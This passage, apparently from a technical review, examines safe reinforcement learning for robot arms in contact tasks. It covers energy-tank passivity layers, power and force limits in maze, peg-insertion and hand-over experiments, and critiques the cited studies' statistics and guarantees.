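Results varied widely between training runs, with the best three averaging 236 successes. The best run's policy had 196 successes and two violations in 200 simulated tests. After further training, it completed all ten physical runs without a violation, including runs with added obstacles and a person pushing the arm with a stick. This result is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 26%, and a policy from an average training run might do worse.

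### Passivity: keeping track of energy

Varying the stiffness can add energy to the arm. A spring stretched by 3 cm stores 0.135 joules at 300 N/m and 0.45 joules at 1,000 N/m. If the policy stiffens the spring while it is stretched, the motors have to supply the difference. A policy that does this repeatedly can feed energy into the arm's motion until the arm shakes or hits something hard.

A robot is *passive* if it can never give out more energy than it started with or received from its surroundings:

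$$\dot E\ \le\ p$$

E is the robot's stored energy and p is the power flowing into it from outside. Engineers can enforce this with an *energy tank*, a running total of the energy the controller may still add. Each addition reduces the total, and when it reaches zero, the controller may not add any more.

*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a policy can learn to be passive or whether passivity has to be enforced. The experiments used the same maze with a force limit of 40 N. Some policies trained with an energy budget as an extra constraint, so the risk critic also learned to predict when the policy would exceed that budget. A separate layer corrects the policy's output by scaling down the motor torques if energy flows out too fast and preventing the stiffness from increasing once the energy tank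 is empty.

Training alone did not reliably keep policies within energy limits. A policy trained with a budget of 4 joules exceeded it in 26 of 300 simulated tests. A policy trained without energy limits always reached the exit when tested without them, but consistently broke them when tested with a budget of 6 joules and a flow limit of 0.5 watts. With the layer switched on, no policy broke the energy limits, and the policy trained without them completed the maze again.

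Energy-aware training still helped, because the policies it produced used up the budget more slowly. But training can also restrict energy too much. Policies trained with both a budget and a flow limit succeeded in only 62% of tests on average, with large differences between training runs.

The physical test had only three runs per policy. The three energy-aware policies completed all nine runs with the layer on. The policy trained without energy limits failed once, when it pressed too hard at a turn. If all four policies were equally reliable, there would still be a one-in-four chance that a single failure came from this one. Zhang and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the arm was passive during the failed run.

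The layer guarantees passivity but not the 40 N limit, which two of the simulated tests exceeded with the layer on. Power is force times speed, so a limit of 2 watts allows 20 N at 10 cm per second but 200 N at 1 cm per second. An arm pushing against a rigid wall without moving delivers no power, however hard it pushes.

### Smoother movements and a power limit

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, combined an energy tank with *movement primitives*, which describe a whole movement as a weighted sum of smooth curves. The policy learns to adjust the weights, so it cannot command a different jerk at every step. A safety layer then multiplies each force command by

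$$\gamma=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{P_{\max}}{p},\ \frac{E}{p\,\Delta t}\Big)$$

Here p is the magnitude of the power the command would produce, P_max is the power limit, E is the energy left in the tank and Δt is the length of a control step. In this version the tank only drains, so a robot that uses up its budget before finishing stops. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed budget can be too conservative.

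They trained the policy in straight simulated corridors and then tested it on a Franka arm in a physical maze about 1 m long, with bends, bumps and deliberately rough walls. The comparison policy chose a new velocity at every step, and both policies had the same safety layer:

| | Movement primitives | Step-by-step commands |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89% | 60% |
| Force exceeded 5% of the time | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
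| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Average progress by the time limit | 70% | 76% |

Because both policies had the layer, the improvement comes from the smoother movements. Huang and colleagues do not report the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals for the success rates.

The layer is supposed to enforce the power limit, but the arm exceeded it 2.3% of the time. A likely reason is that the layer scales commands according to the power they should produce, while the test measured force at the wrist. An unexpected bump can raise that force before the controller reacts. The formal limit therefore applies to the commands, not to what happens at the contact. There is no separate force limit.

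### Telling the policy the force limit

The methods above learn a single limit, but a robot that assembles different parts needs a different limit for each. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) gives the policy the current force limit as an input. In its tests, which are all in simulation, a Franka arm pushes a peg 30 mm into a hole tilted by 17 degrees, with limits between 6.5 and 9 N on the force along the hole.

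The policy chooses the insertion speed, a controller gain and small corrections to a planned motion. The gain sets how stiffly the arm follows its target, and each task specifies an allowed range for it. The policy is not given this range. If it outputs a gain outside the range, the software replaces it with the nearest allowed value, so the gain is guaranteed to stay in range. The force also depends on friction and alignment, and He and Deng state that they only test whether the force stays within its limit.

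The table shows how often the arm completed the insertion without exceeding the force limit. The fixed-gain controller follows the planned motion without learning.

| Condition | Policy told the limit | Policy not told the limit | Fixed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 85.8% | 82.4% | 50.1% |
| Softer contact | 94.8% | 92.7% | 34.6% |
| Stiffer contact | 32.5% | 29.3% | 0.7% |
| Friction above the training range | 14.9% | 15.8% | 0% |
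| Several changes at once | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In ordinary conditions, the policy given the force limit inserted the peg in 96.5% of attempts, but in roughly one attempt in ten it exceeded the limit while doing so. Providing the limit made no clear difference on average, but it mattered when the limit was tight. At 6.5 N, with friction and the gain range held fixed, the policy given the limit succeeded within it 36.9% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the policy without that information. At 5.5 N, the policy given the limit never succeeded within it, although it still slowed down and usually completed the insertion.

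He and Deng replaced the policy's gain requests with a constant and let the software move it into the allowed range. Performance fell only slightly, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Much of the method's advantage over the fixed-gain controller may therefore come from the learned motion and speed rather than the learned gain.

A fixed rule can also tighten the force limit during contact. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) describes one for a UR3e arm that plugs in an industrial connector. The rule lets the arm command a large force along each axis in free space and lowers the limit once the sensor detects contact. In rigid contact, the force the arm commands at one step equals the force it measures at the next, and both settle at a fixed value. The rule responds to measured force, so it limits sustained pressing better than it limits the first impact.

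### Limiting force on a person's hand

A robot arm that takes a screw from someone's palm has to touch the person briefly without pressing hard. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for this task with a reward for gentle contact and a penalty for forces above 50 N. They then added a barrier filter that caps the robot hand's kinetic energy at 0.3 joules, which limits its speed to 0.8 m/s for their assumed moving mass of 0.93 kg.

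The filter guarantees a limit on speed, but a limit on force requires further assumptions about the hand and the arm. Mulkana and colleagues argue that the energy cap also guarantees the force limit. However, the peak force in a simple collision is √(2Ek), where E is the kinetic energy and k is the stiffness of the contact. At 0.3 joules, the force stays below 50 N only if k is below about 4,200 N/m. At 40,000 N/m, the same energy could produce 155 N. The motors can also keep pushing after the collision.

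Twelve people each took part in 30 handovers with the filter on, and all 360 contact forces were below 10 N. The study included no tests of the arm without the filter or with another method. Participants had also been asked to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot pick up the object. The results are good evidence that the complete system is gentle with cooperative people, but they do not show how much the filter contributed.

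### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a Lagrangian method with a learned safe set under the same force limit. Each tests at most one side:

| Task | Force limit | Constrained optimisation tested | Learned risk critic tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover, Mulkana and colleagues | 50 N | CPO and a Lagrangian method, in simulation | No |
| Gear insertion, Ding and colleagues | 15 N, with occasional excess allowed | Augmented Lagrangian | No |
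| Maze, *SRL-VIC* and *Bresa* | Unstated; 30 N | No | Yes |
| USB insertion, Shithil and Liu | Part of a wider set of constraints | Fixed penalty only | Yes |
| Tilted insertion, He and Deng | 6.5–9 N | Reward penalties only | No |

The handover study comes closest to testing constrained optimisation properly. In simulation, Mulkana and colleagues found a violation rate of 0.20% with both their reward and a Lagrangian method, and 2.41% with CPO. Handovers succeeded 87% of the time with their reward, 56% with the Lagrangian method and 33% with CPO. The published rates do not quite match the published counts, since one violation in 1,000 episodes would be 0.1%, not 0.20%.

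Mulkana and colleagues tried five combinations of reward weights and kept the best, but reported no similar search for the other methods, so the result doesn't show that a hand-designed reward is generally better than a multiplier. The weights made a large difference. A policy rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded 50 N in 52% of simulated episodes. Adding the force term cut this to 13%, and the final combination, which also discouraged jerky and hurried movements, cut it to 0.2%.

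Shithil and Liu's USB test, described earlier, compared a fixed penalty with risk critics on a physical arm. But they counted excessive force and entry into forbidden areas together, so the test does not show which method limited force better.
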